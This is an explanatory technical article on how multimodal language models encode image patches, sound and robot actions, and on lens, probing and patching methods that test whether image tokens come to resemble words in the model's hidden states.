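# How multimodal models represent images, sound and actions alongside text

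## How images, sound and actions enter a language model

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of data, such as text, photographs and recorded speech. Most extend language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers add parts that turn a picture or a recording into lists of numbers, and the language model processes those lists alongside the words of the prompt. Some developers also train the model to produce robot movements.

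Inside such a model, a photograph's content might turn into something close to words, or it might keep a distinct form throughout. The difference matters because several methods for inspecting a model describe its internal states in words. These methods can miss image content that never takes a word-like form, in which case an inspector who finds nothing alarming has learned little about what the model took from the picture.

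### How a text model works

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 entries for Google's open Gemma 4 models. A table called the embedding matrix holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each entry. The model looks up each token of the prompt in this table, which turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per position, all of the same length *d*.

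The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a medium-sized model with 32 layers and *d* = 4,096. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. A layer changes a hidden state by adding to it, in two steps. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the full equations; without the rescaling that precedes each step, they come to this:

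x′ = x + Attention(x and the hidden states at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

Here x is the hidden state that enters the layer, and x″ is the one that leaves it. The running total at a position is called its residual stream. FFN stands for feed-forward network, a small network that processes each position separately.

Attention moves information between positions. For position *i*, the layer computes a "query" vector from the hidden state there and compares it with a "key" vector computed from the hidden state at each position *j* up to and including *i*, which gives weights that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies the hidden state at each *j* by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum of the results and adds it to the residual stream at *i*. Each layer runs many of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with its own matrices.

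After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The scores at the last position predict the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

The layers can process any vector of length *d*, whether or not it came from the embedding matrix, and multimodal designs depend on this. The output step, however, can score only items in the vocabulary.

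### From a photograph to image tokens

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant design as two separately pretrained networks linked by a connector. An encoder trained on images or audio produces vectors. The connector, usually very small, maps these vectors into the input space of a language model trained on text.

One example is LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) and revised as LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a bus stop. The software resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model that learned by matching pictures with captions, then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image of height *H* and width *W*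 yields *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches of side *P* (*Beyond Token Stacking*, 2026), so this one yields 336²/14² = 576 patches, in a grid of 24 by 24. Each patch starts out as 588 numbers, three color values for each of its 196 pixels.

The encoder is also a stack of attention layers, but in it every patch can draw on every other. The output vector for a patch in the top left corner may therefore carry information about the bus on the right.

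Next the connector converts each encoder vector *v* into a vector *p* of length *d*. In the first LLaVA it was a single matrix, *p* = *Wv*. LLaVA-1.5 has two layers instead, a form that Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, write out in a later comparison of designs:

p = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · v)

W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices, and GELU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers toward zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The 576 results are the image tokens. They go into the sequence next to the embeddings *e* of the words in the question:

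[p₁, p₂, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, e₂, …]

From there on, the same layers process both words and image tokens. A word enters the model as one of a fixed set of vectors, but an image token can be any vector in the *d*-dimensional space, so the term "token" can be misleading for images.

Training determines where the connector places an image token in the language model's embedding space. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues held the encoder and the language model fixed and trained only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. The training score measured how well the model predicted the caption, and did not directly reward an image token for resembling the word for what its patch shows. Training still indirectly encouraged this resemblance, because the language model's fixed layers had learned from text alone and the connector had to produce inputs they could use.

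Later training can reduce that pressure. LLaVA's second stage also updates the language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a first stage that trains only the connector, followed by one that trains the whole model on about a trillion tokens. Some developers include images from the start of language-model training, so images never have to adapt to a model trained only on text. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) names Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 as examples.

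How much of an image one token covers also varies between models. Qwen3-VL's connector merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one token. Gemma 3 divides an image 896 pixels wide into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 tokens, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each Gemma 3 token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide, which in a busy street scene may contain several kinds of object.

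Sound can enter the same way. The two smallest Gemma 4 models have an audio encoder that processes sound in 40-millisecond slices and passes continuous vectors to the language model. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoders, so the language model's own layers do the processing an encoder would have done. A single matrix multiplication maps each patch of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model's input space, and another maps each 40-millisecond slice of raw audio, which is 640 numbers at 16,000 samples per second.

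### Injection, discrete codes and robot actions

Image features can also bypass the input sequence and enter at intermediate layers. In gated cross-attention, the method of the 2022 model Flamingo, extra blocks between the layers let each text position draw on the image features directly. Suharitdamrong and colleagues give the update as

h′ = h + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(h, image features)

where *h* holds the text hidden states and α is a learned number that starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the language model at first behaves exactly as it did before the addition. In another variant the image features join the language model's existing attention as additional keys and values. Both variants leave only text in the sequence. They have no image position whose hidden state a researcher could follow from layer to layer, so the question of whether image tokens become word-like does not arise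 in the same form.

DeepStack-style models combine the two approaches. Qwen3-VL puts image tokens in the sequence as usual, but also adds features from three depths of the image encoder to the hidden states at the image positions in the first three layers of the language model. The original DeepStack used the later additions to supply a higher-resolution version of the image. For a square photograph, 576 tokens come from a 336-pixel version, and four further groups of 576 come from a 672-pixel version (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*). Anyone comparing early layers in such a model has to allow for these additions, because part of the change from one layer to the next comes from new encoder output rather than the language model's own processing.

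The discrete route makes images more like text from the start. A separate network, the image tokenizer, replaces each region of a picture with a code number from a finite codebook. *MoMa* (2024) reports that Chameleon, an early model of this kind, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, which is part of a vocabulary of 65,536 entries. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) added 131,072 image codes, 4,096 audio codes and 200 reserved slots to the 131,072-entry vocabulary of an existing Swiss text model. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes an audio tokenizer that produces 12.5 codes per second.

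The model looks up an embedding for each code just as it does for a word. A newly added image code has no built-in connection to words such as "bus" or "red", so the model has to learn any connection during training. Apertus 1.5 can output only text, while models that generate images score image codes together with words.

Robot models, known as vision-language-action models, turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *VLM4VLA* (2026) shows a minimal prompt of image tokens, followed by the words "pick up cube" and a special action token. In *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), image and text tokens come first, followed by continuous vectors for the robot's current posture and for short stretches of movement. These vectors have no vocabulary entries, and the movement vectors start as noise. *Uni-World VLA* (2026) describes a driving model that combines these methods. Camera images become discrete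 codes, a small network maps the car's current state straight into the embedding space, and special action tokens mark off each point of the planned path. Unlike images, actions are mainly something the model has to produce, often in a form other than text.

### Why the order of image and question matters

Causal masking limits attention at each position to that position and earlier ones. This lets a model train on predicting the next token without access to that token.

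With causal attention, text that follows an image cannot affect the hidden states at the image positions. Suppose the photograph of the bus stop comes first and the question "What color is the bus?" follows. If the question is changed to "How many people are waiting?", the hidden states at all 576 image positions stay exactly the same at every layer. The first layer cannot bring anything from the question into them, so the second layer receives the same inputs in both cases, and the same is true of every later layer. These hidden states depend only on the image and any text before it, such as a developer's standing instructions. If an inspector finds "bus" in one of them, the word did not come from the question. The model has to combine the picture and the question at later positions.

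Placing the question before the image removes this guarantee. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared image-token states with those for the image shown alone, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the question last, the average was 0.91, below 1 because of the standing instructions before the image. With the question first, the average was 0.86, and it fell to 0.62 for the most affected patches. Most developers recommend putting the image first, but an image sent later in a conversation still follows the earlier text, so its tokens can depend on that text.

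Some models relax the causal attention mask. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) lets all image and question positions attend to one another, so image tokens can "lookahead" at the task even though they come first. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to each other in both directions, but this alone does not let them attend to a later question.

### Three candidate answers

The first candidate explanation is that the connector, perhaps with help from the early layers, translates image tokens into states like those the model produces when it reads words. The ease of building these models supports this explanation. As Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LATENTLENS*, a fixed language model can learn to handle images through only a trained linear map or a shallow network. That would be less surprising if the map produced states the model could already process.

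The second possibility is separation, where image tokens stay in their own regions of the vector space and text positions extract what they need from them. This is possible because attention uses learned matrices, which can extract useful information from a vector that resembles no word, and because training rewards correct answers regardless of the format of the internal states that produce them.

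On the third account, the answer varies with depth. Image tokens might start out unlike words, become more word-like in the middle of the network and perhaps change again near the end. Training does little to make the last layer's outputs at the image positions word-like, because no later layer attends to them and LLaVA's training score leaves out the predictions made there.

The candidates lead to different expectations for four kinds of measurement:

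| Measurement | Translation | Separation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the vocabulary from an image token's hidden state | Words that fit the patch | Unrelated words or fragments | Fitting words at some layers only |
| Distance between image and text hidden states | Small | Large at every layer | Changes with depth |
| Train a simple classifier on text states, then test it on image states | It works | It fails, though one trained on image states works | It works at some layers only |
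| Copy a word's hidden state into an image position | The answer changes as if the picture showed that thing | No sensible change | The effect depends on the layer |

These measurements can disagree. Adding the same large vector to every image state in a model would move the image states far from the text states, making the two look separate. The image states would keep their arrangement among themselves, with buses still close to trucks and far from trees. Centered kernel alignment, a common score for comparing such arrangements, is unaffected by a uniform shift, so it would not change. A researcher who measured only distance and one who measured only arrangement could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

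## How a hidden state is read as words

The numbers in a hidden state have no labels, so researchers describe the state in words by comparing it with vectors whose meaning they already know. Krojer and colleagues describe the steps most of these methods share. A researcher chooses a set of possible descriptions, each with a reference vector, scores the hidden state *h* against every reference vector, and lists the descriptions with the highest scores. The methods differ in where the reference vectors come from and in whether they correct *h* before scoring it.

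### Scoring the vocabulary

The embedding matrix supplies one set of reference vectors. For each word *w* with embedding *e*, the researcher computes the cosine similarity

cos(h, e) = (h · e) / (‖h‖ ‖e‖)

Here h · e is the inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results), and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. This is a natural test for image tokens as they leave the connector, since they enter the model alongside embeddings. It makes less sense deeper in the network, because an embedding does not depend on context. The word "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

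The logit lens takes its reference vectors from the other end of the model. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that comes just before it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the final hidden state as an earlier hidden state *h* plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, which gives the prediction the model would make without the later layers.

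The blog post applied the method to a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle of the network the top word was often a reasonable guess. After the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive".

The same post explains why this might not have worked. Each layer could rotate all its input vectors before doing anything else. A rotation loses no information, but the rotated vectors would no longer line up with W_U, making the readout meaningless. Because a layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, training tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, though nothing enforces this. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave poor results on several models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and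 the small OPT model, the top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The readout also favored some words regardless of the text. In one GPT-Neo model, the readout's average word frequencies differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

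### Correcting for the later layers

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a trained matrix *A* and a trained vector *b*:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Training runs the model on ordinary text and adjusts *A* and *b* to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better on every model tested. But because it is trained to match the final prediction, *A* and *b* can learn to produce that answer directly when *h* contains enough clues to it, leaving out an intermediate step that *h* also contains.

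Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported this behavior and proposed the Jacobian lens, which measures the effect of the later layers. A small change to the hidden state *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* passes through the rest of the network and shifts the final hidden state at *t* and at later positions *t*′. This shift is roughly the original change multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is how far the *i*-th number of the final state moves per unit of change in the *j*-th number of *h*.

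The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling the text used in pretraining:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

This requires one *d* by *d* matrix per layer, computed once for each model. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the direction at layer ℓ for one vocabulary entry. The average includes later positions, so a high score means that a state like *h* tends to make the model produce the word now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the readout as an expectation over anticipated outputs.

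*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on a 34-layer Gemma 3 model. A good continuation of the prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", depends on an animal that the prompt never names. The logit lens first gave words such as "been" and "not". It showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24.

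Averaging also hides some effects. If a direction raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others, the effects largely cancel in J_ℓ. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the method favors "coherent" directions, in which small changes grow consistently as they spread through the network. An average over text prompts may also be less reliable for images, because it describes how the later layers transform states at text positions, and they may transform image tokens differently.

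### Matching against words in sentences

Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens, which describes hidden states using words in context instead of single vocabulary items. They ran 2.99 million captions through a language model and stored the hidden states of the words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 for each vocabulary entry. To describe an image token, LatentLens computes the token's cosine similarity to every stored state and returns the closest matches with their captions. For example, a patch of a church tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

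The match can come from any stored layer, so an image token at the input can match a word's state from halfway through the network. The stored sentence also makes it possible to reassemble words that the model's vocabulary splits, such as "belfry", which becomes "b", "elf" and "ry". However, the results depend on the collection of sentences, and the search always returns a match, even when the nearest stored state is not very near.

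Another group of methods has a language model write the description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one called Patchscopes. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the hidden state at the question mark with the one under study. The model then continues the pattern and, if the method works, names what the state contains. The output can be a whole phrase. However, the model may never have processed such a state in that position, and Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) warn in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that familiar word associations can override what the state contains.

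### Training a probe

A linear probe starts from labeled examples. To test whether image tokens carry information about color, a researcher records hidden states at many patches, labels each patch with its color and fits a simple classifier:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

ŷ is the predicted label, *W* and *b* are the fitted weights, and *g* is usually softmax for categories. The researcher then measures accuracy on patches left out of the fitting. Apart from the rescaling, the logit lens has the same form with W_U in place of *W*, so Krojer and colleagues treat it as a kind of linear probe that needs no labels.

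A probe can detect content that has no entry in the vocabulary, such as a patch's exact place in the grid. But it tests only the property that the researcher chose to label. High accuracy can also mislead, because a probe may rely on something that is only correlated with the property, or fit accidental patterns in a small dataset. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which a second probe is trained on the same inputs with random labels. The difference between the two probes' accuracies, called selectivity, measures how much of the first probe's accuracy goes beyond fitting arbitrary labels.

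A failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

A linear probe trained on image states tests whether those states encode a property in any linear form. Training the probe on text states and then applying it to image states is a stricter test, because the image states must encode the property in the same way as the text states.

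### A worked example

Suppose a model has hidden states of three numbers and a vocabulary of two words, and leave out the rescaling. The vectors for the words, at both input and output, are cat = (1, 0, 0) and dog = (0, 1, 0). The hidden state at one image position is *h* = (0, 3, 5), and the later layers do nothing except swap the first two coordinates. The Jacobian is then the same for every input:

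J = [0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1], so J h = (3, 0, 5)

Suppose also that the third coordinate records how bright the patch is. The methods give these results:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Cosine 0 with cat, 3/√34 ≈ 0.51 with dog | Dog |
| Logit lens | Score 0 for cat, 3 for dog | Dog, with probability 0.95 |
| Jacobian lens | Score 3 for cat, 0 for dog | Cat, with probability 0.95 |
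| LatentLens, if "cat" in "a cat in bright sunlight" has the stored state (0, 2, 4) | Cosine 26/√680 ≈ 0.997 | That sentence |
| Linear probe for brightness | Weights (0, 0, 1), output 5 | Bright |

The model's output here is "cat". The logit lens assigns 95% probability to the wrong word, so a high probability doesn't show that a readout is correct. A tuned lens could learn the swap and would then also give "cat". LatentLens needs no correction here because the stored state comes from the same layer and uses the same coordinates.

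Neither the logit lens nor the Jacobian lens shows the third coordinate, although it is the largest. It could be 5 or 500 without changing either word's score. LatentLens reflects it only because the state of one stored sentence has a similar value. If the closest state in the collection were (0, 3, 0), the cosine would drop to 0.51, but LatentLens would still return the sentence stored with it, which would not mention brightness.

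Unlike this model, real models have far more vocabulary entries than dimensions, so the word vectors can cover the whole space, and then every direction affects some scores. Content without a word of its own may therefore slightly change the scores of many unrelated tokens instead of having no effect. The list of top words then looks like noise or shows whatever else is in the state. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found lists they could not interpret, and did not know whether the cause was errors in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognize.

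### What the readouts miss

Many concepts take more than one token. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", which requires the idea of a black hole. The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could equally be the start of "black coffee", and in experiments by Gurnee and colleagues it stood for "blackmail". Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" does not solve the problem, because "hole black" has the same average.

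Gong and colleagues' method has the model complete likely first tokens into phrases. It then puts each phrase in a fixed sentence, runs the sentence through the model and compares the resulting hidden states with the original. They tested it on five models with 2,400 prompts that each depended on an unstated phrase. The correct phrase ranked in the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a later variant, the R-lens. When they added the correct phrase to the candidates, it ranked in the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens, so most failures came from not proposing the phrase.

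A list of words also omits how the words relate to each other. If the top words at an image position are "red", "blue", "bus" and "car", the list does not show which vehicle is red.

Both lenses are least reliable in the early layers. According to Barez and colleagues, the Jacobian lens gives useful results between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the method to study uncertainty, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth, for example at layer 40 of 60. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers hold little that a word could express or hold such content in a form that the averaged Jacobian cannot recover. The lenses' unreliability in these layers matters for image tokens because the translation account places the conversion into word-like states in the connector and the early layers.

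The logit lens can also mislead because it uses the model's output step, which scores possible next words, and these may differ from what the state contains. Krojer and colleagues showed a model a picture of written text. At a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a likely next word that the patch does not show. LatentLens may also have this problem to some extent, since text states near the end of the network increasingly reflect the next word, and two states could match because they predict similar next words.

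### Present, word-like and used

Information is *present* in a hidden state if some procedure, such as a probe trained on image states, can recover it. It is in *word-like form* if a method built only from the model's word vectors or text states can recover it. It is *used* if changing it changes the model's output. In the worked example, brightness is present but is not in word-like form for this small vocabulary.

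The model may still use brightness. The output at the image position doesn't depend on it, but attention could carry it to a later text position, where the model could turn it into a word. Information that isn't word-like could therefore affect the answer without appearing in a vocabulary readout of the image position.

To test for use, researchers have to intervene. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some internal states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with three runs:

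1. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its hidden states. It answers "Paris".
2. The model processes "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome".
3. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one from the first run.

If the answer in the third run shifts toward "Paris", the saved state was enough to change the answer in that setting. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions. The same procedure works on images. A researcher can take the hidden state for a patch of a red bus, insert it at the same position in the run for a blue bus, and check whether the model's answer about color changes.

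Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. Barez and colleagues describe a version called amnesic probing, which deletes only the direction *w* that a probe has found:

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

Deleting the direction *w* = (0, 0, 1) from the state (0, 3, 5) leaves (0, 3, 0). If performance on a task then drops, that direction mattered for the task. If performance doesn't change, the model may still be using a second copy of the information stored elsewhere.

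Gurnee and colleagues use a similar method to exchange two words inside a hidden state. They measure how much of each word's Jacobian-lens direction the state contains, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. In the worked example, the direction at this layer is (0, 1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0, 0) for "dog". The swap turns (0, 3, 5) into (3, 0, 5). The later layers turn that into (0, 3, 5), so the output changes to "dog" and brightness stays at 5. A researcher who relied on the logit lens and tried to delete "dog" by removing the direction (0, 1, 0) would delete "cat" instead.

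Probes and interventions often give different results. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer image model to count black shapes. The model gives its answer from one extra position that collects information from the image patches. They took a picture of two shapes and a copy with one shape removed, then copied the hidden state of the remaining shape from the first picture into the model's run on the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such states. In the last layers, probes were more than 90% accurate, but replacing the states had no effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving partial information to the answer position, while the complete count reaches the shape positions too late to affect the answer.

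*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in Chameleon. A probe could tell the study's tasks apart at every layer, apparently from words such as "True" and "or", but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into features and found that those that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected behavior. Intervening on features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as intervening on features chosen by their match to the probe.

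Interventions also have weaknesses. Replacing a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, including any prediction of the next word, so a changed answer does not show which part caused it. Patching only along a probe's direction narrows this down, but the researcher must first find the right direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different measures and different ways of altering the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model. They also found tentative evidence that some alterations put the model into states it does not normally produce. This risk is considerable when a researcher copies a word's hidden state into an image position. If the answer turns to nonsense, the cause may be that the state does not belong there, in which case the test reveals little about how the model represents the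 picture.

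## Whether image patches become words

If training turns image tokens into something like words, a vocabulary readout at a patch of a bus should give "bus". Testing this requires knowing which positions hold the model's information about the bus. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) located this kind of information in LLaVA-1.5 by removing image tokens, then read the tokens with the logit lens.

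### Removing an object's image tokens

Neo and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a public collection with labeled objects. They chose simple scenes in which the target object appeared once and covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. A model can sometimes guess an object from its surroundings, so they kept an image only if the model identified the object in the original but not when noise covered it.

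To remove a token, they replaced it at the language model's input with an average image token computed from 50,000 other photographs. The model then described the picture, said whether the object was there, or answered a question such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
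| Object only (12.6 on average) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| The 40 most influential by a gradient method | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 random tokens | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The drop of over 70% that the paper highlights therefore occurs only when the adjacent tokens are removed too, and the drop on the yes-or-no test is smaller. The adjacent tokens probably matter because the image encoder mixes information between patches. The sample may also be small, since the percentages in the first two columns are all rounded multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests about 40 images per test.

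Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, ran a larger version with 2,248 objects. They made control images by painting over the object with plausible background. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, replacing an object's tokens (on average 8% of the total) cut the share of objects that the model listed from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 56.6%. On InternVL3.5, a newer model, replacing the object's tokens cut the share from 83.3% to 33.2%.

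Both experiments indicate that information about an object is mostly in and around its own patches. They don't show whether that information is word-like, because replacing a token removes everything in it.

### Reading object patches with the logit lens

Neo and colleagues read out the top word at image tokens in 170 images with larger objects, and counted a match when that word was the object's label. At the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the object's tokens matched. That layer was on average 25.7 out of 33, so the words appeared late. In a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, 6.5% of the tokens matched.

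These figures are somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen separately for each image, but they also exclude readouts that fit the patch without matching the exact label. At one patch of a patterned sweater, for example, the readout gave "diam", probably the start of "diamond", and "cross". Both describe the pattern, but neither would match a label for the whole object.

Some of the words had no detectable effect on the answer. In a picture of apples, numbers appeared at background patches, possibly as a count of the apples. Removing the tokens for those patches did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the readout. Neo and colleagues suggest that the numbers may be a by-product of the language model's processing.

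The readout can also miss words that another method would find. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to image tokens at layers 26 to 28 and got mostly commas, articles and prepositions. It then removed a component common to text states, and the same patches gave "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples, but they show that a low logit-lens score can come from the readout as well as from the image token.

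### Comparing patches with words in sentences

To test whether the choice of reference vectors explained the low scores, Krojer and colleagues applied three methods to the same image tokens: similarity to the input embeddings, the logit lens, and LatentLens, which looks for the closest word in a large set of stored captions.

Krojer and colleagues built nine models for the comparison by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector, on captions averaging 167 words. The language models stayed fixed, so training could not adapt their states to the images.

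For each model, layer and method, GPT-5 judged the five best-matching words for each of 100 patches, taken from 100 images. It received each image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbors. It sorted fitting words into concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what is in the box) and global (present elsewhere in the image). A token counted as "interpretable" if at least one of its five words fit in any of these ways.

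The paper's authors checked the judge against their own annotations in 1,020 cases and found that it agreed with them in 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.68, which implies chance agreement of about 51%. The judge is reasonably reliable for comparing methods, but its judgments differed from people's in roughly one case in six.

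Averaged over all layers of the nine controlled models and six existing ones, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. In the controlled models, LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. The older methods varied far more. With the input embeddings, 34% to 62% of tokens were interpretable in the OLMo models but fewer than 20% in the Qwen2 models. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of every model and rose to between 60% and 80% near the end of the OLMo models.

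Tuned lenses, which correct the logit lens for later layers, did not close the gap with LatentLens. Krojer and colleagues trained them on image tokens from 2,000 pictures and tested them on four of the models. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens scored slightly higher on one model and lower on three. For OLMo with CLIP, the logit lens scored 34.3%, the tuned lens 25.2% and LatentLens 72.3%.

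Image tokens can be word-like even when the encoder hasn't learned from captions. The encoder DINOv2 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned by matching images with text, yet Llama 3 scored 77.4% for interpretable image tokens with DINOv2 and 62.3% with SigLIP. The DINOv2 models wrote worse captions, however, scoring 4.3 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale against 6.6 to 7.1 for the others, so having many interpretable image tokens doesn't guarantee good descriptions.

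The connector's training task mattered much more than its design. Replacing its three layers with a single matrix changed the score for OLMo with CLIP by only 0.2 percentage points, and training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5. But when Krojer and colleagues trained the connector to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was, the score fell from 72.3% to 38.1%. The words that still counted were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Image tokens apparently come to resemble words because training on captions rewards this.

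The six existing models gave uneven results:

| Model | Tokens interpretable with LatentLens, average over layers |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 55% to 62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33% to 35% |

According to the paper's summary, most image tokens are interpretable in all the models studied, but this is not true of the last two. Size alone cannot explain their low scores, since Molmo-72B is larger than both.

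### Image tokens start partway through the network

In most of the nine models, when an image token entered the language model, its closest LatentLens match was a text state from layer 8 or 16. A match from the earliest layers might be expected, because text states there are still near their embeddings. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo with SigLIP, for example, most of the closest matches at the input came from layer 8. When the image tokens reached layer 8, they matched text states from that same layer. All six existing models showed the leap too, although in Qwen2-VL-7B it went only to layer 4. The depths are approximate because the stored captions covered just eight layers.

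A likely reason is that an image token reaches the language model after the image encoder has combined information from the whole picture. For text, the model's early layers must still work out what an ambiguous word means in its sentence. An image token therefore resembles a word that the model has already processed in context.

Krojer and colleagues found a patch of a building close to "stories" as used in "building with many stories". The patch matches one use of the word, and the vocabulary embedding of "stories", which has to cover tales as well as floors, may be a poor guide to that use. This changes what it means for a patch to "become a word". On the older view, the connector would place the patch near the vocabulary entry "building", and failure to find it there would count as evidence against translation.

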